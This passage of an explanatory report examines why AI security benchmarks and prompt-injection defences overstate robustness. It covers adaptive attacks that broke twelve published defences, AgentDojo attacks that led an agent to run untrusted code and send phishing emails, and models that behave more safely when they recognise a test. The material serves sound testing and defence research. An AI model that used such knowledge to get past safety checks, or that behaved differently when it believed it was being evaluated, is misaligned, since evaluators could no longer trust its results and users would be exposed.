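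In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) examined a related problem with three detectors, Protect AI's and two versions of Prompt Guard 2. Biswas set each detector's threshold on one public collection of direct injections, then used the same threshold on jailbreaks and on injections in emails and tables. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%, depending on the detector and the kind of attack. The detectors gave most of the missed attacks an attack probability close to zero, so a person reviewing only borderline cases wouldn't have found them.

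### Weaker evidence of memorisation

*GuardNet* (2026) claims that Protect AI's detector had memorised public data. The detector got an F1 of 1.000 on a test set that overlapped with public data, but 0.000 on JailbreakBench's requests, which the paper treats as unseen. That contrast is misleading because JailbreakBench's goals are requests for harmful content and the detector is built to find injections, so it could score zero without having memorised anything. Fomin also found that the detector caught none of the plain harmful requests in his collection.

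Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared ten guardrails on 1,300 public prompts and 145 he wrote for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy fell from 51.1% to 24.8%.

Those figures combine harmful prompts, which a guardrail should block, with harmless ones, which it should allow. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, but only ten of the new ones were. Llama Guard allows nearly everything, so it got most of its public score from the harmless prompts. Young's totals imply that it blocked about 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones, which is no clear decline. Qwen3Guard's decline was real. It blocked about 90% of the harmful public prompts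 but only about a third of the new ones. (Young's list of sources contains 100 more harmless prompts than his total. These estimates use the total, which fits the accuracies he reports.)

Young acknowledges that even Qwen3Guard's result doesn't prove it was trained on the public prompts. He presented many of the new requests as business or research questions, which might get past any guardrail more often than openly harmful requests would.

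### New attacks on defences that had passed

In January 2025, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, published a comparison of AgentDojo's existing attacks with newly developed ones. The target was an agent running on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that had best resisted AgentDojo's attacks. The US team and the UK AI Security Institute developed the new attacks for this model on a random selection of AgentDojo's office tasks, then tested them on office tasks they had set aside. This kept them from tuning their attacks to the test tasks, just as developers should avoid tuning defences to them.

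The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's bank, travel agency and chat service, although the team had developed them only for the office. The agent also often carried out attack goals that the team added to the suite, such as running a program from an untrusted web address and sending phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet.

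*The Attacker Moves Second* retested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used the benchmarks from those papers and some additional ones. Their attacks included several kinds of automated search and a competition with more than 500 human participants. They checked the successful attacks by hand in case an evaluator had wrongly counted them as successes.

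| Defence | What it does | Success rate of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | Emphasise the user's task in the prompt | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds protective wording optimised on known attacks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against injections | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against injections | 96% |
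| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter inputs | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters inputs | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% for an attacker who knew the design |

For the twelfth defence, Data Sentinel, the researchers measured whether an attacker could make a model do a different task. The model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as a model without the defence.

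The contrast with static attacks was greatest on AgentDojo, where the suite's own attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. PIGuard held up best among the filters, although it did badly in Liu's test. Liu's 2.1% applies only when PIGuard makes very few false alarms, and *The Attacker Moves Second* notes that the filters it tested already flagged more harmless data than the other defences did.

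These success rates show whether a determined attacker can break each defence, not how often a typical attacker would. The researchers chose the attack they expected to work best against each defence, assumed the attacker had plenty of computing power, and gave the search the filters' confidence scores. They didn't try to measure how much harder each defence made the attack, so a defence that turned a five-minute job into a week's work would still have done badly in the table.

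Neither study shows how much of the difference is due to tuning. An attack designed for a particular defence should do better than an old one even if the developer had never seen the old one. To separate the two effects, CAISI could have run both kinds of attack on the previous version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was much weaker against the known attacks. If the new attacks had worked equally well on both versions, that would have meant the upgrade protected only against known attacks, whereas a lower success rate on the upgraded version would have meant it had also gained some general resistance. In either case, the 11% greatly understated what a skilled attacker could do.

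### The same problem with image classifiers

Researchers had already faced this problem with programs that label images. An attacker can change an image slightly so that the program mislabels it, and published defences repeatedly failed against variants of known attacks. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack, a fixed combination of automated attacks that the tester doesn't need to adjust. It became a standard test, which made it harder for developers to choose a weak attack and report success. Researchers still debated whether passing it showed robustness, because an attack designed for a particular defence might succeed where AutoAttack failed.

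According to *The Attacker Moves Second*, the image research also showed that training on a fixed set of attacks gave little protection against adaptive ones. Producing new attacks throughout training gave meaningful protection, but only against the type of attack used.

People are still better than automated attacks at breaking language models, whereas automated attacks on image classifiers took little computation and worked better than anything people could devise by hand. On a selected set of cases in *The Attacker Moves Second*, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one human participant succeeded in every case. This compares one search with hundreds of people, but it suggests that an automated standard test for language models would currently miss more than AutoAttack did for image classifiers.

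### Do models recognise the tests?

A score could also mislead if a model behaves more safely when a prompt looks like a test. Such a model might refuse a HarmBench request in a scan but grant it to a hotel guest, whereas a model that learned to refuse the request by training on the test will refuse it in both cases.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examined 37 models with published weights and found that 24 could detect evaluations better than chance, though not very well. The best had an AUROC of 0.714, where guessing would give 0.5.

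Nayan and colleagues also tested the effect of framing requests differently. Presenting requests as hypothetical reduced outright refusals by 5.8 percentage points. They measured 140 framing effects on HarmBench, and 21 were statistically significant, with compliance rising by as much as 30 points. At the usual 5% threshold, about seven of 140 would be significant by chance, so some of the effects are probably real. But most framings made no clear difference.

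The models may have changed their behaviour for reasons other than recognising a test. Jailbreakers present requests as hypothetical because it sometimes works, and it might work even on a model that can't detect tests. Nayan and colleagues found that a model's ability to detect tests and the effect on its behaviour varied independently, and they conclude that no single awareness score can predict how safe a model will be in use. The study shows that framing can change a benchmark result considerably, but it gives no figure the hotel could use to correct a scan.

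A tester can look for the effect by sending the same request twice, once in the suite's standard wording and once within the kind of conversation the assistant normally has. If the assistant refuses only the standard version, its score on the suite is too optimistic, whether it memorised the wording or recognised a test.

### What static suites are still good for

A static suite of 200 prompts takes 400 model calls, including the judge's. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, as originally run, makes 512 queries in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 queries to produce one short string. A company can run the static suite every time it changes its software, but few could run a search that large so often.

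Repeating the same prompts is also a good way to catch regressions, changes that break something that used to work. Suppose four of the 200 attacks succeed against the booking assistant in March, and 30 succeed in April after the hotel edits the system prompt. If the evaluator and settings are also unchanged, the edit has probably weakened the assistant. The comparison works even if the developer tuned the assistant to all 200 prompts, because the hotel is looking for a loss of protection that the assistant had before.

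Tuning reduces the value of a clean result much more than the value of a successful attack. Suppose that, after years of tuning, a well-known attack works on only 10% of unsafe assistants and 1% of safe ones. If the attack fails, the odds that the assistant is safe improve by a factor of just

0.99 ÷ 0.90 = 1.1

If it succeeds, the odds that the assistant is unsafe rise by a factor of

0.10 ÷ 0.01 = 10

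The attack's success also matters in practice, because anyone can copy the attack from a public library. The tester should read the reply first, in case the evaluator wrongly marked the attack as successful.

Critics of static tests still see some value in them. CAISI calls public frameworks an important foundation for security research, and its staff spent several days fixing and extending AgentDojo before publishing their improvements. *The Attacker Moves Second* says that passing static tests is necessary but not sufficient for robustness. It also acknowledges that filters that fail against adaptive attacks can still stop unsophisticated attackers. Those attackers are the most likely to send a prompt straight from a public library.

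## How can test suites be reused with less bias?

Testers can keep some prompts private, replace prompts on a schedule, write attacks for each target, use an evaluator from another source, and bring in people who haven't seen the shared library. Each remedy reduces a different bias but does not address others.

| Remedy | Bias it reduces | Bias it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private test set | Tuning to known prompts | Gaps in the choice of attacks | Outsiders can't check it |
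| Scheduled replacement | Tuning that builds up over time | Gaps, if the same people write the new prompts | Old and new scores aren't comparable |
| Attacks written for each target | Tuning, and some gaps in the library | Blind spots of the attacker model | More model calls, results harder to repeat |
| Evaluator from another source | Shared mislabelling | Missing attacks | People to settle disagreements |
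| Testers who start without the library | Shared gaps | Ideas that most testers have in common | Expert time |

### Private test sets

Lakera, which sells a prompt-injection detector, runs PINT, a benchmark for such detectors. It has 3,007 English inputs, including attacks, ordinary chat messages, documents, and harmless texts that look like attacks. The code is public, but Lakera keeps the inputs private so that nobody can train on them. Lakera's *Assessing GenAI Security Solutions in the Wild with PINT* claims that developers have overfitted to every public benchmark in the field, so much that the scores are uninformative. That claim is too strong, since Liu exposed PIGuard's weakness using public benchmarks.

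Lakera promises never to train its product directly on PINT's inputs, but outsiders have to take this on trust. Even if Lakera keeps the promise, its product may have an advantage, because some of the attacks come from Lakera's own database and its detector could have learned from similar entries there. Other attacks in this private test come from public collections, which competitors may have trained on.

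*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot test from MLCommons, a non-profit that runs industry benchmarks. The test has 24,000 prompts in 12 categories of harm. Half of them form a practice set, which developers can request, and half form the official set, which MLCommons keeps confidential. MLCommons drew both sets at random from the same pool, so comparing a model's results on them can reveal whether it has memorised prompts. Suppose a model gives unacceptable replies to 4% of the practice prompts and 5% of the official ones. If the prompts are independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand tests, so the developer has probably trained on the practice set.

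A developer could still tune a model to the prompts' style without this check detecting it. The same three suppliers wrote nearly all the prompts, so a model that had learned to recognise their writing would do equally well on both sets. PIGuard's high score on BIPIA's held-back attacks was misleading in a similar way.

A private set also becomes less private each time somebody uses it to test a model that runs on its developer's servers, because the tester has to send the prompts there. Ghosh and colleagues list this risk among many ways a benchmark can fail. One common safeguard is a canary, a distinctive string that testers put in the data so they can check later whether a model has learned it. AILuminate's first version didn't have one. MLCommons has benchmarked 109 models, according to its paper *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, although it can test models with published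 weights without sending their developers anything.

MLCommons relies partly on rules instead. It can exclude a developer who tunes a model to refuse the benchmark's topics, and it forbids developers from advertising a result for a system they have since changed. Breaking the rules can lead to a permanent ban.

### Choosing attacks by a rule

Keeping prompts secret doesn't help if the suite contains the wrong attacks. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) tested 39 language models with and without jailbreaks in *AILuminate Security*. Jailbreaks lowered the average share of acceptable replies from 79.9% to 60.1%, but some tactics had a large effect and one had almost none. They concluded that the result depends critically on which tactics a benchmark includes.

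Their score gives every tactic equal weight, so adding weak tactics makes all the models look better. If two tactics each lower the share of acceptable replies by 40 points, the average drop is 40. Adding two tactics that each lower it by 4 points brings the average drop to 22, although the models are as easy to attack as before.

*A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing attacks by how they work. It sorts attacks into four branches: small changes to the wording, encodings, open persuasion such as role-play, and requests that depend on how the attacker combines or orders their parts. Each attack belongs to exactly one category within a branch, and testers sample across the categories. This should stop famous role-plays from dominating the total, and it lets an auditor see why a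 suite includes one attack and omits another.

There is little evidence yet that the method works. MLCommons (2026) says the classification is not a benchmark release. Maple and colleagues held back comparative results because they hadn't measured the evaluator's errors separately for each kind of attack. Their scheme also excludes multi-turn conversations, translation and indirect injection, so it wouldn't test for a refund instruction hidden in a guest review. A special rule admits attacks that get heavy press coverage or spread quickly among practitioners, which could bring back some of the bias towards famous attacks.

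The same people may also work on both a new suite and an old one. Leon Derczynski, first author of the garak paper, contributed to both of MLCommons' jailbreak papers. His experience probably improved them, but a buyer shouldn't assume that the gaps in garak and the MLCommons benchmark are unrelated.

### Replacing prompts on a schedule

MLCommons keeps reserve prompts that it can move into AILuminate's official set. If models do much worse on the new prompts than on the ones they replace, the old prompts may have leaked. This check works only if the two groups are equally hard on average. The easiest way to arrange that is to draw both from one pool before anyone uses either. Lakera also claims it can produce new versions of PINT.

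Each replacement makes scores harder to compare over time, which is why garak prints a checksum with its overall score. MLCommons requires anyone who publishes a result to give the benchmark's version and to label results from retired versions as obsolete.

A custodian can reduce this problem by replacing only part of the suite each time. If it replaces the oldest quarter every three months, no prompt stays in use for more than a year, and the hotel can compare its results on the three-quarters of prompts that consecutive versions share. If its booking assistant does better on the shared prompts but worse overall, the new prompts are the likely reason.

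### Writing attacks for each target

Attacks written for a particular target avoid the problem of memorised prompts, and they have broken many defences that passed static tests. Ghosh and colleagues report a preliminary study by the company PRISM Eval in which a program refined its prompts against a target, raising their effectiveness from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Techniques that worked on one system were often less effective on others, so a fixed suite may happen to work better against one target than another.

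In Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a program starts from a set of known attacks and has a language model rewrite them. It keeps the versions that cause worse failures or add variety, and discards near-duplicates. It also has to reach a minimum level of coverage:

coverage = categories with at least one attack above the threshold ÷ all categories

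Wei and colleagues used six categories, including data leaks and misuse of tools. Forty versions of one jailbreak that caused only data leaks would therefore give a coverage of 1/6.

They claim that, with the same number of queries to one model, GPT-OSS-20B, their program found 47 validated weaknesses, while human experts found 12, fixed templates 18, and an earlier automated method 23. The difference is large, but the comparison covers only one model and was run by the developers of the winning method. Their program also starts with attacks from vulnerability databases and academic papers, which attack libraries draw on too, so it could have some of the same gaps. The totals don't show how many of the experts' 12 weaknesses were among the program's 47.

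When every target gets different attacks, testers need another way to compare results, such as estimating how much a successful attack costs. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks four leading models by what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably. These figures are best read as upper limits, since a more skilled attacker might spend less.

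### Adding a second evaluator

Goel and colleagues suggest choosing evaluators from a different provider than the target, to reduce shared blind spots. AILuminate uses several models as a jury, partly because a single judge might favour systems from its own developer. Adding a judge can take little extra computing, as it did when Erez and colleagues added one to a garak scan. Most of the expense comes from having people read the replies on which the evaluators disagree.

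Adding a second evaluator helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose two evaluators each mislabel 10% of 1,000 replies. If their errors are independent, they disagree on about 180 replies and are both wrong on about 10. A person who correctly settles the 180 disagreements reduces the errors from 100 to about 10.

Now suppose the correlation between their errors is 0.5, perhaps because both evaluators were trained on the same labelled data. They disagree on only 90 replies but are both wrong on 55. The second pair looks more reliable, and its disagreements take half as long to check, but it leaves more than five times as many errors undetected. The person should therefore also read a random sample of the replies on which the evaluators agree.

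### Testers who start without the library

The hotel could give one team the booking assistant and a description of its job, and withhold the shared library until the team has written up its findings. Testers who first read hundreds of role-plays may think of more role-plays instead of noticing that the assistant reads guest reviews and can issue refunds.

The evidence for this approach is indirect and mixed. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, people succeeded where an automated search failed, but the experts in Wei and colleagues' comparison found the fewest weaknesses of any group. Testers who work separately may also make the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did, even if they never open garak. To measure the benefit, a company could randomly assign testers to start with or without the library, then count the confirmed weaknesses each group finds that the library would have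 missed.

### Estimating what two teams missed

If two teams test the same assistant, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many weaknesses both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They mark some animals, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose team A finds 30 weaknesses, team B finds 20, and 12 are common to both. Team A found 12 of B's 20, or 60%. If B's findings are typical of all the weaknesses, A also found about 60% of the total, N:

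30 ÷ N = 12 ÷ 20

N = 30 × 20 ÷ 12 = 50

Together the teams found 30 + 20 − 12 = 38, so about 12 remain. With a standard correction for small samples, the estimated total is 49, and the 95% range runs from 38, the number already found, to about 61.

Suppose instead that both teams begin with the same library, so their findings are no longer independent and the overlap rises to 18. Together they have found 32 weaknesses, and the estimated total becomes 30 × 20 ÷ 18 ≈ 33, which suggests that only one remains. If the assistant really has 50 weaknesses, 18 are still undiscovered. The 95% range also narrows to about 32 to 36, so the estimate looks more precise even though the range excludes the true total.

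The method assumes that one team's finding a weakness doesn't change the other team's chance of finding it. A shared library breaks this assumption by making the teams' findings overlap more, while dividing up the work makes them overlap less. If A tests only the chat box and B only the guest reviews, they may have no findings in common, and the formula then divides by zero.

It also assumes that, for at least one of the teams, every weakness is equally easy to find. In practice, some are much easier than others. Suppose each team has an 80% chance of finding each of 25 easy weaknesses and a 20% chance of finding each of the other 25. On average, each team finds 25, and 17 of these are found by both. The estimate is then 25 × 25 ÷ 17 ≈ 37 instead of 50, even though the teams worked independently. This is the problem Eckhardt and Lee described. For teams that did similar work, the estimate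 should be treated as a minimum, and it can never include weaknesses that neither team had any chance of finding.

Both teams must test the same version of the assistant, and every finding must be real. If six of A's 30 findings are false alarms that B didn't report, the estimate should be 24 × 20 ÷ 12 = 40, so the false alarms added ten. Someone also has to decide which findings match. If A lists ten wordings of one role-play as ten weaknesses and B lists them as one, the overlap will look too small. It is better to count each combination of a goal and the flaw that allows it as one weakness, such as a refund triggered by an instruction in a guest review.

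### What a report should disclose

A reader can't usually calculate how independent two tests are, but five disclosures would make it possible to judge.

| Disclosure | Why the reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Attack library, version and changed settings | Two scans with garak's probes will miss the techniques that garak lacks |
| Sources of the goals, with the number of goals and templates | A new suite may reuse an old list, and templates can inflate the number of prompts |
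| Evaluator and its error rate, by type of attack | Tools with the same judge mislabel the same replies |
| Attempts per goal and messages per attempt | Extra attempts and longer conversations can change the success rate |
| Whether anyone tuned the defence on the same material | A clean result on familiar prompts is weak evidence |

The number of messages matters because a model can resist single prompts but still comply with an attack during a conversation. Cisco (2026) found that the difference between single-prompt and conversation attack success rates ranged from 34.74 points in one direction, for Nova Lite, to 55.25 points in the other, for Gemini 3 Pro.

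An evaluator's error rate is itself an estimate, so the report should give the number of replies that people labelled to obtain it. Goel and colleagues suggest that testers could decide beforehand how precise it has to be. For 95% confidence, the number of labels is roughly

n ≈ 3.84 × (1 − p) ÷ (p × ε²)

where p is the error rate and ε is the relative error that the tester will accept. To measure an error rate of 10% to within a fifth of its value, or between 8% and 12%, the tester needs about 860 labels. An error rate of 1% would need about 9,500. Goel and colleagues therefore suggest setting a minimum rate, below which the tester accepts an absolute limit on the error instead. They also mention a method that stops as soon as the labels are precise enough, which often takes about an eighth as many.

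Official guidance supports parts of this list. NIST's voluntary 2023 AI Risk Management Framework recommends that organizations document their test sets, metrics and tools, and involve independent assessors or staff who weren't front-line developers of the system. These aims are broad enough that a company could claim to meet them by naming garak without giving its detectors' error rates. OWASP's 2025 entry on prompt injection recommends regular adversarial testing, but that advice doesn't cover how to report the results.

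Goel and colleagues designed a more detailed list for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems, and also relate it to NIST's framework. It includes the benchmark's version, the evaluator's configuration, and a log of prompts, replies and attack settings. An auditor could use these records to reconstruct much of a test. The list omits the origin of the goals and whether anyone tuned the defence, although the benchmark's plan assigns someone to track where its data came from. Ghosh and colleagues cover tuning in their list of possible safeguards, which includes a rule that developers must disclose how they trained or changed a model to raise its score.

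### Open or secret attacks?

HiddenLayer, a security company that develops a prompt-injection detector, argues that public benchmarks remain essential for transparency and access. Outsiders can find and fix mistakes in them, as CAISI did with AgentDojo. Public attacks also let a small company test its chatbot without buying a service or asking permission.

Developers can train on public attacks, and criminals can copy them. Goel and colleagues compare the risk of copying to the risk from ordinary software flaws, where a researcher tells the supplier privately and typically waits 30, 60 or 90 days before publishing. They kept their jailbreaks secret. They also withheld the names of the source papers, because the list would have revealed much of the test.

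This secrecy prevents the checks that a buyer most needs. The hotel can't find out whether the MLCommons jailbreaks overlap with garak's probes, so it can't judge how much a second test adds. MLCommons also doesn't reveal which models are on AILuminate's jury, because a developer could put the same jury in front of its own model and get a perfect score. Ghosh and colleagues considered Llama Guard for the jury, but a buyer whose other tool uses Llama Guard can't tell whether AILuminate uses it too.

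Secrecy also doesn't apply equally to everyone. Goel and colleagues planned to describe the attacks privately to the owners of the systems they tested. This is responsible because the owners can then fix the weaknesses, but they could also use the information to tune their models to the next test.

Limited access is a possible compromise. Maple and colleagues recommend releasing the benchmark's materials under access controls, so that qualified auditors can reproduce the results. MLCommons also plans to develop attack code that others can validate. The auditors would have to be independent of both the benchmark's developers and the companies whose models it tests, and the public would still have to trust them. A custodian could make them easier to trust by publishing retired prompts, so that outsiders could check old labels without spoiling the current test.

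The custodian can also publish a hash of each private prompt, a short code that a program calculates from the text. Goel and colleagues include hashes in their records for auditors. If the custodian publishes the hashes before a test, people could detect a swapped prompt once it becomes public. Two custodians could compare hashes to count the prompts they have in common without showing each other the text. But changing even a comma changes the hash, so an auditor would need access to both collections to find reworded copies.
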